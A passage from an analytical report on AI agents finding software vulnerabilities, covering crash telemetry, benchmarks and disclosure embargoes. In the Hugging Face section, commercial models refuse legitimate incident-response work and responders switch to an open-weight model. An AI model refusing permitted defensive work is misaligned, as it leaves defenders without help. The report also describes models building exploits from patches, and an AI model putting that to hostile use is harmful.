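The last two rows are based on one run each, and the others on three. The gain from the commercial decompilers could be chance, since most of it came from two components, but the losses at the bottom are too large to be chance. Without symbols, the agent ran more experiments on the file-system drivers, but only 1.5 in 100 caused a crash, compared with 4 in 100 with symbols. It turned crashes into valid findings about as well as it did with symbols, so the names that symbols provide seem to have helped it decide what to try. Outside the file-system drivers, removing the symbols made no clear difference.

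Source code has many more names than Microsoft's public symbols, as well as comments and types, and it makes a sanitizer build possible. It very likely helps further, but nobody outside Microsoft can say by how much. A guess that it doubles the agent's yield would be consistent with the table, but a tenfold increase would need some other mechanism.

Agents can do a lot with a binary that has no symbols. In *CyberBinGym* (Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), three agents reproduced the target flaw in 88, 85 and 64 of 100 tasks. They also had the repaired binary to compare, and without it the best agent's rate fell from 90% to 55% on a sample of 20 tasks. According to *Veritas* (2026), for such agents to be reliable, conventional analysis has to recover the path that data takes through the program before the model makes a claim, and a real run has to confirm the claim afterwards. A maintainer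 can get that path from the source with almost no effort.

### What CyberGym's four levels measure

CyberGym (Wang et al.) tests how much information beyond the source code helps an AI agent. It uses 1,507 real vulnerabilities that OSS-Fuzz found in 188 open-source projects. The agent has to write an input that crashes the old version of the program, with sanitizers on, but not the repaired one. It gets the source at all four levels of information, so the results don't show how much the source itself helps. The right-hand column below, which is not part of the benchmark, shows who would hold the information at each level in real life.

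| Level | What the agent receives | Who has it outside the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The source code before the repair | Everyone if the project is open, otherwise the vendor |
| 1 | Also a short description of the flaw | Maintainers during an embargo, then everyone |
| 2 | Also the trace of a crash, with function names and line numbers | Whoever receives the crash report |
| 3 | Also the repair and the repaired code | Everyone, once the project publishes the fix |

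An agent using GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, reproduced 3.5% of the flaws at level 0 and 9.4% at level 1, which adds a description with a median length of 24 words. Wang and colleagues say that the crash trace and the repair raised the rate much further. The level 0 figure understates what the agent could find, because it got no credit for crashing the program through a flaw other than the one the researchers had in mind. In a separate test on 431 projects, which counted any previously unknown flaw, GPT-4.1 found 7 and GPT-5 found 22.

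The difference between CyberGym scores at levels 0 and 3 shows how much private knowledge of a flaw helps someone who already has the code. In an open-source project, that knowledge is most of the maintainers' advantage over the public. How much it helps depends on the model. *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*, by the security company depthfirst, reports that Claude Mythos Preview scored 83.1% at level 1 in April 2026 and that several companies now claim more than 90%. It argues that the benchmark is saturated, partly because some of the remaining failures come from errors in the tasks. If a model can reproduce nine in ten flaws from a one-sentence description, adding a crash trace can improve its success rate only slightly.

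So if a halt froze models at today's level, a vague hint would be nearly enough for both attackers and defenders to find a flaw. Finding one without a hint is still harder. In Shi and colleagues' benchmark, which requires agents to find, prove and repair flaws, agents repaired known flaws well but had much more trouble finding and proving them. Source code should matter most when there is no hint, because the agent has nothing else to go on.

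### Figures from companies that sell testing

Aikido's *Why code access drives higher ROI in AI Pentesting* reports on more than 1,000 AI-run penetration tests, which are authorised attacks on a customer's own system. White-box tests, where the tester can read the source code, found 7 times as many high and critical flaws as grey-box tests, where the tester has some inside access, such as a login, but no source code. They also needed 15 agent launches per finding, compared with 31 for grey-box tests. Aikido sells tests that read the customer's code, and the figures are its own. Its customers also weren't a random sample, so those who handed over their code may have had larger or messier applications than those who didn't.

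A more careful comparison found a smaller difference. In a study that Aikido paid for, the security firm Doyensec ran Aikido's code-reading tool and its rival XBOW, which tests from outside, on two open-source applications at the same price of $4,000. Aikido's tool found 49 verified flaws, 9 of them high or critical, and XBOW found 31, 5 of them high or critical. Aikido's lead was less than double on either count, and the products differ in more than access to source. Only three findings overlapped. XBOW found 28 flaws that Aikido's tool missed, so a defender who has the code would be unwise to test only by reading it.

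Testers also report the effect from experience. The course page for *SEC536*, from the security training organisation SANS, describes testers who returned to systems that a skilled human had tested a year earlier, began with an AI review of the source code, and found five critical flaws on the first day. The account may well be true, but the testers introduced AI and source code at the same time, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

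The factor of seven and the small gap in the Android experiment might both be right. An agent attacking an Android app without source can still decompile the app and read a rough version of its logic, while an agent attacking a web service without source has nothing to decompile. Source code would therefore help most where attackers have no binary either. This explanation fits both results, but the factor of seven is a vendor's uncontrolled figure, so a controlled experiment on hosted services would be more useful than another benchmark on open-source libraries.

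### What open-source maintainers still hold

Under model parity, reading public source code gives its maintainers no edge, since attackers can turn on sanitizers and run OpenAnt just as easily.

Maintainers already have a working build, and the construction of CyberGym-E2E suggests that this can be hard to set up. Shi and colleagues started with about 1,200 vulnerabilities for which they could already compile both the broken and the repaired program, then asked an AI agent to get each project's tests running. About 800 survived that stage. The others failed mainly because the agent couldn't sort out compilation problems, couldn't find the tests or rewrote the build scripts too heavily. Human experts then rejected 26% of the remainder. A maintainer's test machines run these suites on every change. The maintainer's lead is short-lived, though, because an attacker has to solve the setup problems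 only once per project and needs the test suite only to check a repair, not to find a flaw.

Maintainers also know what the software is supposed to do. A sanitizer can detect a memory error in any program, but no general tool includes the rule that a particular app should never unlock a front door at another app's request. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, one agent found such a flaw in the home-automation app Home Assistant, which accepted reports of the phone's location from any other app on the phone. If a household had set its door to unlock when the phone came home, another app could have opened the door by sending a false location. The maintainers had no public record of the flaw before then.

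The researchers wrote 81 generic checks, such as whether the app crashed, and 414 app-specific checks. None of the generic checks fired in the 80 successful runs that used them. Only the app-specific checks, which state what each app must guarantee, detected the successes. Writing them took about 30 hours per app. A maintainer could write them faster and probably better, then use them to sort incoming reports. Attackers can infer many of the same rules from the code and documentation, as the researchers did, so the maintainer's advantage is more in saved effort than in secret knowledge.

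Maintainers' last advantage is that they can change the code. When they find a flaw, they can remove it for everyone who installs the fix, whereas an attacker who finds it gains only one way in. Private reports also describe flaws to maintainers before the public learns of them, which gives maintainers roughly the information in CyberGym's level 1.

### Stolen source code

Attackers can steal closed source code. In October 2025 F5, whose BIG-IP devices direct and filter network traffic for large organisations, disclosed that a nation-state attacker had kept long-term access to its systems and downloaded files, including some of the BIG-IP source code and information about flaws that F5 was still working on. F5 said it had found no sign that the attacker had altered its code or its build process.

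At the end of 2020, Microsoft reported that intruders had viewed some of its source code. It said that it doesn't rely on keeping its code secret and plans its defences on the assumption that attackers know it. In March 2024, it reported that a Russian state group it calls Midnight Blizzard, which it also blames for the earlier intrusion, had got into some of its code repositories.

That is the right assumption for a company of that size, but AI models make it more harmful to be wrong. Thieves used to have to understand millions of lines of stolen code well enough to find the weak places, and a small team might never have finished. The pipeline that reduced OpenSSL to 49 functions would do the same for stolen code, at a cost that any intelligence service can afford. Under a halt, the thief and the vendor would then be analyzing the code with equally capable models.

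The thief is still worse off than the vendor in some respects. A stolen copy becomes outdated as the vendor changes the code, although the oldest code changes least and often has the oldest flaws. The thief may have only part of the code and no working build, and so can't use sanitizers. If the vendor notices the theft, it knows which code has leaked and can search that part first. This helps less the longer the vendor takes to notice, because the thief can search the code in the meantime.

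The attackers able to steal source code from F5 or Microsoft are mostly state services, which are also the group of most concern in the disarmament claim. Ordinary criminals usually have to work from the binary.

### When attackers control the build system

Access to the build system is one of the defender's advantages, and an intruder who gets it can do more damage than one who only reads the code. In the standard example, attackers planted a program on the build server of SolarWinds, which makes network-management software. The program waited for a build to start, swapped one source file for an altered copy and put the original back afterwards. SolarWinds signed the resulting software and sent it out in ordinary updates from March 2020, and as many as 18,000 customers installed it. The security firm FireEye discovered the attack that December while investigating a break-in to its own network.

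Static analysis, AI review and the developers' own reading would not have caught the SolarWinds backdoor, because they all examine the source repository and the backdoor existed only in the binary. The customers exposed were those who installed updates promptly.

Open-source projects can be compromised too. In 2024, someone added a backdoor to XZ Utils, a compression library included in most Linux systems, after spending about two years earning its maintainer's trust. The code that activated the backdoor appeared only in the release archives that distributors use to build their packages, so people could have read the public repository without seeing anything wrong. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found the backdoor because logins on his test machine were taking half a second too long.

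The remedy is to compare what the source should produce with what the company or project ships. In a reproducible build, separate parties compile the same source on separate machines and check that the binaries are identical, so a swap on one build server shows up as a mismatch. For XZ, the useful comparison was between the release archive and the repository. These checks are tedious but need no AI. When files differ for innocent reasons, though, skill at reading binaries helps people find the differences that matter. Wijayadi and colleagues note that the ability they measured could help defenders assess binaries from other companies, which may be the only check available to a customer who can't see the source.

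### Which software keeps the advantage

Defenders' advantage is most likely to last in hosted services. If the code never leaves the company, outsiders have neither source nor binary, so a better decompiler doesn't help them. The owner can also test on an isolated copy, as OpenAI did. Attackers must steal the code to get the same access, and the owner can keep changing it without waiting for customers to install anything.

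Source code gives defenders less of an advantage when closed software ships to customers. GPT-6 Sol's results on Windows suggest that a determined attacker with a current model can find plenty of flaws without the source. The vendor still has sanitizers, complete names and a test suite, and probably finds more flaws per dollar. Vendors can increase this advantage by publishing fewer symbols, since the agent in the Windows experiment lost more than a third of its findings when symbols were removed. But that would also hinder independent researchers who use the symbols to find and report flaws, and Microsoft presumably has good reasons for publishing them.

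Defenders of open-source software get their advantage mainly from private vulnerability reports, knowledge of what the program should guarantee and the authority to fix it, because attackers can read the code too. A volunteer project with two maintainers may not have time to use any of these. Open-source code also limits the advantage of hosted services, since a typical web service runs the company's private code on top of many open-source libraries that attackers can read.

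## What do crash reports and attack monitoring show defenders?

A software vendor can collect reports from a billion customers' computers. An attacker can buy the same product and run the same fuzzers on it, but can't easily get those reports. The vendor's difficulty is picking out a security flaw, or an attack, from an enormous number of reports about everyday failures.

### How a crash becomes a bug report

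The best-documented crash-reporting system is Microsoft's Windows Error Reporting. When a program crashes, Windows records facts such as the program's name and version, the component that failed and the position of the failing instruction. If the user agrees, Windows sends these to Microsoft, whose servers check whether the problem is already known and request more data only if it is new. Hunt, Glerum and colleagues (2009) write in *Debugging in the (Very) Large* that the system covered a billion machines and collected billions of reports over ten years.

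The servers sort the reports into buckets, each meant to hold crashes with a single cause, and engineers work through buckets instead of individual reports. The sorting is imperfect, since one mistake can crash a program in several places and different mistakes can crash it in the same place. In a presentation, Microsoft (2010) claimed only that bucketing "mostly works", but it makes the volume manageable. Microsoft estimated that 1% of flaws cause half of all crashes, according to Dark Reading's *How Windows 'Crash Dumps' Aid Defenders*, so fixing the flaws behind the largest buckets helps the most users.

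The number of crash reports in a bucket is a poor guide to how serious a security flaw is, because an attacker who uses a flaw sparingly causes few crashes. Engineers therefore also rank crashes by how useful they might be to an attacker. A crash while writing to an address that outside input may control is more worrying than a crash while reading from address zero. Before releasing Windows Vista, Microsoft fuzzed it for 14 months, over more than 350 million runs. According to Microsoft's *The History of the !exploitable Crash Analyzer* (2009), similarities among the resulting crashes led its engineers to build a tool that ranks crashes this way.

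Someone still has to find the mistake in the code, which is often hard because a program can crash long after the error that caused it, as the image reader with the four-byte overrun might. But skilled people with the source code can work from very little information. In October 2015 a researcher announced on Twitter that he had found a way to crash the Windows kernel. Microsoft's *Tales from the MSRC* (2017) describes how the company's response team started from his screenshot of a single crashing instruction and could trigger the flaw themselves in less than 24 hours.

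Crash reports clearly help developers find ordinary bugs. John Lambert, who worked on security at Microsoft, said on the podcast *Darknet Diaries* that static analysis and similar efforts led to about 100,000 changes in Vista's code. Crash reports then exposed 5,000 bugs that this work had missed. Most of them probably had nothing to do with security.

### Checking a small sample of running programs

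Sanitizers would make crash reports more precise, but they slow programs too much for daily use. *GWP-ASan* (Serebryany, Denton and colleagues, 2023) describes a compromise that Google, Apple, Mozilla and Meta all use in some form.

When a program requests a block of memory, the tool occasionally puts the block on its own page, between two pages the program may not access. If the program runs past the end of the block into a forbidden page, the processor stops it immediately. Once the program releases the block, the tool forbids access to that page too, which catches use-after-free errors, in which a program keeps using memory it has released. Guarding every block this way could multiply memory use a hundredfold, so the tool uses a random countdown to pick a few. Meta's default sampling rate in its Android apps is 1 in 1,000. Android turns the tool on in one of every 128 program launches,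 which uses about 140 kilobytes of memory on an average phone.

A sample that small will almost certainly miss any single occurrence of an error. If an error happens n times across all users and the tool has a chance p of catching it each time, the chance of at least one report is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is one in 100,000, an error that happens ten million times a year would produce about 100 reports, while one that happens a thousand times would have a 1% chance of producing any. An attacker can check every block in a laboratory, but will see only the errors that the laboratory's own inputs trigger. The vendor gets reports of errors caused by documents, websites and hardware that no tester thought to try.

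Each report lists the functions running when the error occurred, when the program requested the memory block and, for a use-after-free, when the program released it. Developers can often use this information to fix the bug without reproducing it. Engineers closed only 13 of the reports from Apple's version because they couldn't diagnose them.

| Where the tool runs | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|
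| Google's server software | 2019 to 2023 | More than 300 bugs fixed in 2019, rising to more than 550 in 2023 |
| Chrome | 2019 to 2023 | 271 bugs filed, 176 of them possibly exploitable |
| Android's system programs | 60 days from May 2023 | 1,972 distinct failures, from about 11.7 million reports |
| Apple's own software | April 2021 to September 2023 | 3,748 bugs filed, 1,438 fixed with a code change |

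Most of Apple's remaining reports were duplicates. At Apple, the tool also found bugs in code that nobody had changed for over 20 years. In Chrome, it was the first to report 218 of the 271 bugs.

These figures come from the companies that built the tools, and they date from before AI agents searched code at scale. Agents may since have found many of the same bugs by reading the code. The tool covers only memory that a program requests while it runs, and it is more likely to catch errors that ordinary use triggers often. Serebryany and colleagues saw roughly half of the bugs only once and suspect that many more have never appeared. An attacker's best flaw may need an input that no ordinary user would create, so normal use would never reveal it.

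### The crash report behind MS08-067

Crash reports can also reveal attacks, because exploits can fail. An exploit written for the English version of Windows may crash the Chinese version, whose internals differ slightly. Lambert realized this mattered in 2007, after a customer told Microsoft about an attack on Windows DNS, the service that translates internet names into addresses. DNS hardly ever crashed, and when Lambert and his colleagues looked at the few crash reports they had, all of them came from attacks. Microsoft could have spotted these attacks well before the customer called.

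Lambert began to study how exploits fail and to search crash reports for those patterns. By his recollection, Microsoft was receiving over a billion reports a month. Bucketing removed the repeats, and he narrowed the rest by considering where an attack would show up. A malicious Word document usually attacks as the victim opens it, so a crash an hour into editing was of little interest. This reduced the number of reports to millions and then to hundreds of thousands.

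On 25 September 2008 he opened a crash report about a Windows service. The service had already crashed millions of times because worms (programs that copy themselves from machine to machine) were attacking computers that lacked a 2006 fix. This report also contained attack code, but its list of component versions showed that the computer had the fix, so the attacker had to be using a flaw that Microsoft didn't know about.

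Lambert read the source code but couldn't find the suspected flaw. Microsoft would not act until someone identified the faulty code, and the response team was reluctant to take an engineer off confirmed flaws to investigate a single report. A colleague named Andrew agreed to look, expecting to rule out a flaw, but after a couple of days he found one that a worm could use to take over computers without a password.

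Microsoft could then use crash reports to follow the attacker, who was moving through Malaysia, Japan and Singapore and always fetched further software from the same server. The company's malware analysts had much less evidence. In an interview on the website of LevelBlue, a security company, one of them recalls finding very few samples in the team's huge collection that used the flaw.

Microsoft released the fix, MS08-067, on 23 October, four weeks after Lambert opened the report. According to *More detail about MS08-067, the out-of-band netapi32.dll security update* (Microsoft, 2008), the company didn't wait for its monthly release day because attackers were already compromising fully patched machines. The flaw affected every supported version of Windows. In *MS08-067 Released*, Budd (2008) urged customers to test and install the fix as soon as possible because a worm might be able to spread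 through the flaw on Windows XP and older versions.

Crashes from the original attacker stopped that day. Lambert then saw crashes from security companies testing the flaw, and a few days later from new attackers, who had presumably studied the fix. He thinks 400 million machines installed the fix within a week. Many others did not, and on 1 December Virus Bulletin's *Worm targets MS08-067 vulnerability* (2008) described a widespread worm infecting them. Conficker, the best-known worm to use the flaw, eventually infected about ten million computers, by Rhysider's count.

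Lambert believes that a careful attacker might have kept using this flaw for years if the crash reports hadn't exposed it. An equally skilled outsider would have had no such clue. But Microsoft acted because one employee pursued one report that his colleagues thought was probably nothing. Microsoft had valuable data but too little expert time to read it.

### Decoys and monitored computers

Defenders can also watch for attacks that succeed. A honeypot is a decoy computer with no real users, so any attempt to log in or send it commands is suspicious. Honeypots work well against attackers who scan the whole internet. Endpoint monitoring software runs on real computers and reports events such as downloads, new programs and network connections to a central service. A company that watches many machines can spot an exploit early, as Amazon did with one for the web programming language PHP.

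Bilge and Dumitras (2012), in *Before We Knew It*, used such records to work out how long zero-day attacks had gone unnoticed. The security company Symantec had logged the program files that customers downloaded on 11 million computers since February 2008, including files that nobody yet knew were malicious. Bilge and Dumitras searched this log for the fingerprints of malicious files that Symantec had later linked to known flaws. If a file appeared in the log before the public learned of the flaw it used, someone had been exploiting a zero-day.

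"Before We Knew It", a study of Symantec's records, identified 18 zero-days from 2008 to 2011, 11 of which had not previously been known as zero-days. The attacks lasted from 19 days to 30 months before disclosure, averaging 312 days, with a median of eight months. Symantec had the records all that time, but nobody could tell that they mattered without knowing which files were malicious.

Fifteen of the 18 zero-days reached fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million computers, and eight reached three or fewer. This explains why honeypots rarely catch zero-days. If an attacker picked 1,000 of the 11 million computers at random, the chance of hitting any of 100 decoys among them would be less than 1%, and real attackers choose targets that look valuable.

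One of the 18 cases conflicts with Microsoft's account. Bilge and Dumitras date attacks on the MS08-067 flaw to February 2008 and count Conficker among them, whereas Lambert saw a handful of crashes that September and says Conficker adopted the flaw after the fix came out. Microsoft's account is more credible, because Bilge and Dumitras counted a file as an attack if its fingerprint matched a threat that Symantec linked to the flaw. Conficker also spread in other ways, so an early file may not have used the flaw. Removing this case would barely change the average, but the same problem could affect the other large case, a Windows flaw that the Stuxnet worm used. Attacks on that flaw were also first seen in February 2008, the month the log began, and Bilge and Dumitras warn that attacks near the start of the log may have begun earlier than it shows.

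After disclosure, attacks on these flaws increased by a factor of between 2 and 100,000. The comparison is rough because the researchers counted downloads before disclosure and antivirus detections afterwards, but that difference can't explain a rise of several orders of magnitude. The number of different malicious files using each flaw also rose, by a factor of at least 183. Secrecy limits a zero-day to a few victims, and publishing the fix reveals the flaw to attackers who can then use it against anyone who hasn't installed the fix.

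In the latest yearly count from Google's threat intelligence group, *Look What You Made Us Patch*, Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) tracked 90 zero-days that attackers used in 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023. These counts include only detected attacks, so the true numbers are higher, and a change from year to year may come from better detection or more careful attackers. The 2025 count ends before Claude Mythos Preview appeared, so it can't settle Saxe's claim that AI has not brought a surge in break-ins.

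### What existing models can do with the records

If training halted, defenders would still have telemetry but would have to interpret it with existing models. The best recent evidence on this comes from the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), language models were already sorting its security alerts, and a pattern across several alerts exposed the intrusion. After commercial models refused the job, responders used agents running GLM-5.2 to go through a log of more than 17,000 events, reconstruct the timeline, list the passwords and access keys the attacker had touched, and separate real damage from decoy activity. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days.

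Hugging Face was assessing its own work and published no check of the agents' conclusions. It also said it had improved its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. The attack ran over a weekend, so the original warning may well have waited for someone to read it. Hugging Face could not identify the attacker from the records, and when it published its account on 16 July, it didn't know which model was behind the attack. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI disclosed its models' involvement on 21 July.

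Still, GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model, so nobody can withdraw it. It was useful because Hugging Face had the log. An attacker with the same model would have known what it had done, but not which actions had set off alerts.

Crash reports should suit today's models even better than security logs do, because an agent can check its answer more easily. If it thinks it has found the flaw behind a crash, it can try to make the program crash again. Wang and colleagues found that their agent reproduced flaws far more often when it had a crash trace. Agents could also investigate reports that no engineer has time for, including the many bugs that Google's tool recorded only once. In 2008 Lambert had to persuade a busy team to look at one strange crash. With models that already exist, a vendor could now have an agent spend an hour on each of several thousand crashes. Many of those hours would go to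 crashes caused by failing hardware or by memory that an earlier error had corrupted. Chrome's security staff already discard over a quarter of their sampled crashes before filing a bug.

### What the reports leave out

Except for accidental bugs like those GWP-ASan catches, telemetry mostly records attacks that have already begun, so the first machine to report a new exploit belongs to a victim. Sometimes defenders learn of an attack only when the attackers announce it. Charrier and colleagues describe criminals who had begun using a zero-day in Oracle's E-Business Suite, which companies use for tasks such as accounting, by August 2025. Executives at many of the affected firms began receiving extortion emails in late September.

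A reliable exploit may leave no crash. Lambert never knew whether his attacker's tool failed once in a hundred attempts or once in a thousand, so he couldn't estimate from the crashes how many attacks had succeeded. AI models may make this worse, because an attacker can have an agent test an exploit against every common version and language edition of Windows before using it. That would remove the failures that exposed the MS08-067 attacker. So if attackers and defenders have equally capable models, crash reports may become less useful for detecting attacks, even as they become more useful for finding bugs.

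Many attacks involve no memory error. Memory corruption accounted for only about 35% of the zero-days that Charrier and colleagues tracked in 2025. Others came from weak access checks or designs that were insecure even when the software worked as its developers intended. The Home Assistant flaw, which let one app unlock a front door by sending a false location, would never have produced a crash report. Endpoint monitoring might record what an attacker does after getting in through such a flaw, but defenders would have to recognise that an apparently normal action was hostile.

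Some software sends defenders no crash reports or attack data. Most routers, firewalls and similar devices at the edge of a network can't run endpoint monitoring, which is one reason spies favor them. Charrier and colleagues counted 14 zero-days in such devices in 2025 and think the true number is higher.

An open-source library usually has no reporting system of its own, so reports of crashes inside it go to whoever made the application that includes it. The application's maker may pass the bug on, as Mozilla did with some bugs it found in other people's code, but the library's maintainers depend on that goodwill. The Linux kernel has a version of Google's tool built in. By 2023 this version had found more than 60 bugs in the kernels that Google runs, while the public kernel's history contained 12 fixes that mentioned the tool. Serebryany and colleagues explain that collecting the reports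 from many machines takes extra tooling. Google has this tooling, but volunteer maintainers generally don't.

### When attackers have the information too

Attackers can also exploit crash data if it leaks. In 2013 journalists alleged, from leaked documents, that the US National Security Agency (NSA) was using Windows crash reports to learn about computers it wanted to break into. A report can reveal which versions of which programs a machine runs, which helps an attacker choose an exploit. The security experts Dark Reading consulted still thought that crash reporting helped defenders far more than it hurt them. Encrypting reports in transit removes the easiest way to read them, but anyone who breaks into the vendor's systems could take the whole archive, including crashes from unfixed flaws. After the theft at F5, vendors have reason to guard crash archives as closely as source code.

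Attackers also learn from defenders' published repairs, a source of information that telemetry can't match. In 2008 they took a few days to turn Microsoft's fix into new attacks, even though they had to start from a compiled update. Open-source projects make this easier because each repair appears in a public repository, often before users can install it. An agent can check every change to a popular project and pick out those that look like security fixes, and GLM-5.3 has already built working Firefox exploits from such changes. A large vendor can at least watch its crash reports for the attacks that follow. The maintainers of a small library usually have no such reports, so they have no direct way of knowing whether attackers are using a flaw they have fixed.

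## How long can a vulnerability stay secret while it is fixed?

Open-source maintainers' main advantage is being told about flaws privately, but that advantage lasts only until someone else finds the same flaw. For years, most of the software industry assumed that the fix would come first.

### Who learns of a flaw, and when

Anthropic's procedure is a convenient example because the company reports thousands of flaws and publishes its rules. Its models scan open-source projects and list suspected flaws. Six outside security firms try to reproduce them, discard the false alarms, judge how serious the rest are and write the reports. Anthropic's (2026) dashboard listed 37,966 suspected flaws on 2 November 2026, of which the firms had reviewed 6,376 and confirmed 6,009. Anthropic also sends some findings to maintainers without this check, sometimes at their request.

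The March version of Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* (2026) gives maintainers 90 days from receiving a report to fix the flaw, and may give them 14 more if they are making progress. If they don't reply within 30 days, Anthropic takes the report to an outside coordinator, an organisation that puts finders in touch with vendors. If attackers are already using the flaw, the target is seven days. After a fix comes out, Anthropic generally waits another 45 days before publishing the full technical details, to give users time to install it.

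At first, only the finder (perhaps a security firm) and a few maintainers know about a vulnerability. More people need to know when several organisations ship the same code. For example, most people get the Linux kernel through a distribution such as Debian, Ubuntu or Red Hat, and each distribution prepares its own update. The finder may therefore tell all of them and agree on a date when everyone will publish.

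Deadlines exist because a vendor under no pressure can leave a flaw unfixed for years. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, popularized the 90-day deadline. Project Zero (2019) reports that one vendor became 40% faster at responding to reports about the same product over seven years, and that another doubled the regularity of its security updates in response to the policy. Google extended the deadline in only 10 of 2,103 cases. The best-known extension was for Spectre and Meltdown, a pair of flaws in computer processors, which stayed private for 216 days.

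Until November 2026, Project Zero gave vendors 90 days to fix a flaw and kept the details private for 30 days after the fix. In an example from Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, a vendor ships a fix on day 47 and the details come out on day 77. If the vendor had no fix by day 90, Project Zero published the details unless the vendor could finish within another 14 days.

Project Zero also announces reports of flaws before the flaws are fixed. On 3 November 2026, Project Zero's *reporting transparency* (2026) listed flaws in Apple's image frameworks with a deadline of 28 January, without describing them. Attackers learn from such a list which product to search, but that is much less information than the one-sentence descriptions from which current models can reproduce most of the flaws in CyberGym.

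### The chance that an embargo holds

Suppose other people find a given flaw at a steady average rate r, and we divide an embargo of length T into n very short periods. The chance that somebody finds the flaw in any one period is about rT/n, so the chance that it stays private for the whole embargo is about (1 − rT/n)^n. As the periods get shorter, this approaches the exact probability, exp(−rT).

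The best-known estimate of r comes from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. In 2017 its researchers Lillian Ablon and Timothy Bogart studied a private collection of 207 exploits, built between 2002 and 2016 by a group they nicknamed BUSBY. They checked how many of the underlying flaws other people had since found and made public. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon's talk about the study, gives the rate as 5.7% a year.

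Setting exp(−r) = 1 − 0.057 gives r ≈ 0.059 a year for the formula. A 90-day embargo lasts 0.247 years, so a flaw stays secret throughout with probability exp(−0.059 × 0.247), or about 98.6%. On that estimate, a finder who reported 100 flaws would expect one or two to become known before their embargoes ended.

The formula only roughly fits RAND's own data. Ablon and Bogart also measured the rediscovery rate over 90-day periods and got 0.87%, where the formula gives 1.4%. Over all 14 years they got 40%, where it gives 56%. They fitted an exponential curve to the flaws' lifetimes and got an average of 6.9 years. That implies a higher yearly rate, r = 1/6.9 or 0.145, at which a 90-day embargo holds about 96.5% of the time. The yearly figure they measured is probably low because they checked the collection at the end of each interval, which left little time for others to rediscover flaws BUSBY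 had found shortly before, and they reported the median interval.

A 90-day embargo looked safe under any of these figures, but Ablon told CyberScoop (*Zero-day study*) that the researchers could count a rediscovery only if somebody published it. Jason Healey of Columbia University criticized the RAND study on the same point in The Intercept (2017). He said that people who worry about secret stockpiles are concerned about flaws that two parties both keep secret, which RAND couldn't observe.

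### Flaws that more than one person reported

Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris published a much higher estimate the same year in *Measuring Vulnerability Rediscovery*. They took flaws reported to software projects and counted how often somebody else reported the same one. According to Schneier, 15% to 20% of the flaws had at least two independent finders within a year. The figures for Android were 13.9% within 60 days, 20% within 90 days and a little over 21% within 120 days, and the figure for Chrome was about 13% within 60 days.

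In Lawfare's *Rediscovering Vulnerabilities*, Herr, Schneier and Morris call RAND's study excellent and explain that it addresses a slightly different question from their own paper. RAND studied flaws that a professional group had kept for its own use, while they studied flaws that had already been reported, often in products where many researchers look for bugs to collect rewards. Their sample is closer to the embargo case, because embargoed flaws have also been reported. But most of the second finders they could see also reported the flaw privately, which doesn't break an embargo.

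A constant rate doesn't fit all the Android figures. A rate that fits the 60-day figure correctly predicts 20% at 90 days, but its prediction of 26% at 120 days is too high. One likely reason is that some flaws are easier to find than others. The easy ones get second reports early, so the flaws still without one after three months are mostly hard to find. Second reports also stop once a project fixes a flaw, because nobody needs to report it anymore.

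So an average rate can mislead a maintainer by making an obvious mistake in a popular program look safer than it is and an obscure mistake look more exposed than it is.

### Eleven reports in six weeks

In April 2026 Himanshu Anand, a security analyst at Cloudflare, reported a flaw that let anyone order goods from an online store for free. The vendor told him he was the eleventh person to report it in six weeks, according to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*. Someone who handled incoming reports told him that when one person finds a flaw with an AI tool, nearly identical reports now regularly follow within days.

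Ten other finders in 42 days is a rate of about 0.24 a day. At that rate, a five-day embargo has about a 30% chance of holding (exp(−1.19)), and a 90-day embargo has no realistic chance.

This is one extreme case, which Anand wrote about because it was striking, and bounty hunters test for flaws that let people take a store's goods for free. If the reports came in waves, the formula's steady rate is also wrong, and the risk was much higher in some weeks than in others. All eleven people known to have found the flaw reported it, so the embargo held as far as anyone knows, but Anand worries about others who may have found it and kept quiet.

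Whether an embargo holds therefore depends on the rate at which people who will exploit or publish the flaw find it. Nobody knows what share of finders would do either. The last row below assumes one in ten, purely for illustration.

| Rate of rediscovery | 5-day embargo holds | 30-day embargo holds | 90-day embargo holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 5.7% a year | 99.9% | 99.5% | 98.6% |
| Android in 2017, 20% in 90 days | 98.8% | 92.8% | 80% |
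| Anand's case, every finder counts | 30% | under 0.1% | about 0 |
| Anand's case, one finder in ten counts | 89% | 49% | 12% |

Cutting an embargo from 90 days to 30 makes little difference at RAND's rate, where both embargoes hold, or at Anand's full rate, where both fail. It helps most in between, when somebody hostile finds the flaw about once every 55 days. At that rate, a 30-day embargo holds 58% of the time and a 90-day embargo 19%. Whether the new deadlines make sense therefore depends on whether hostile parties now find typical flaws at rates in that middle range.

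### Copy Fail, Dirty Frag and other evidence from 2026

In late April 2026 a team called Xint Code published Copy Fail, a flaw in the Linux kernel that let an ordinary user take full control of the machine. An AI scan had found it in about an hour. It affected nearly every Linux distribution released since 2017, and within days Iranian attackers were using it to take over servers.

Dirty Frag, another flaw that lets attackers take control of Linux machines, followed a week later. The researcher Hyunwoo Kim had found it and agreed a five-day embargo with the distributions so that they could prepare their fixes together. Within hours, other people who had independently found the same class of flaw published it, before any distribution had a fix ready. Microsoft confirmed within 24 hours that attackers were using it.

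The attention that Copy Fail drew to the kernel may have made Dirty Frag's embargo more likely to fail. When one flaw becomes public, people run their tools on similar code, so the rate of rediscovery can jump for a few weeks. Dirty Frag shows that an embargo lasting only days can fail, but not how often that happens. Another embargo that year, on a flaw in PHP, ran for two months.

Other evidence suggests that rediscovery has become common, but doesn't measure how common. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) quotes the developers of OpenSSH, which administrators use to log in to remote servers, who have "seen a number of cases" in which AI tools identified a security bug and a different researcher later found it independently. They now release fixes more often instead of saving them up. Willy Tarreau, who maintains the load balancer HAProxy, has received reports of the same flaw several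 days in a row. In a discussion that Elektroniktidningen reported, he told other maintainers that embargoes are pointless for flaws that widely available tools can find, since someone can publish the flaw again the next day.

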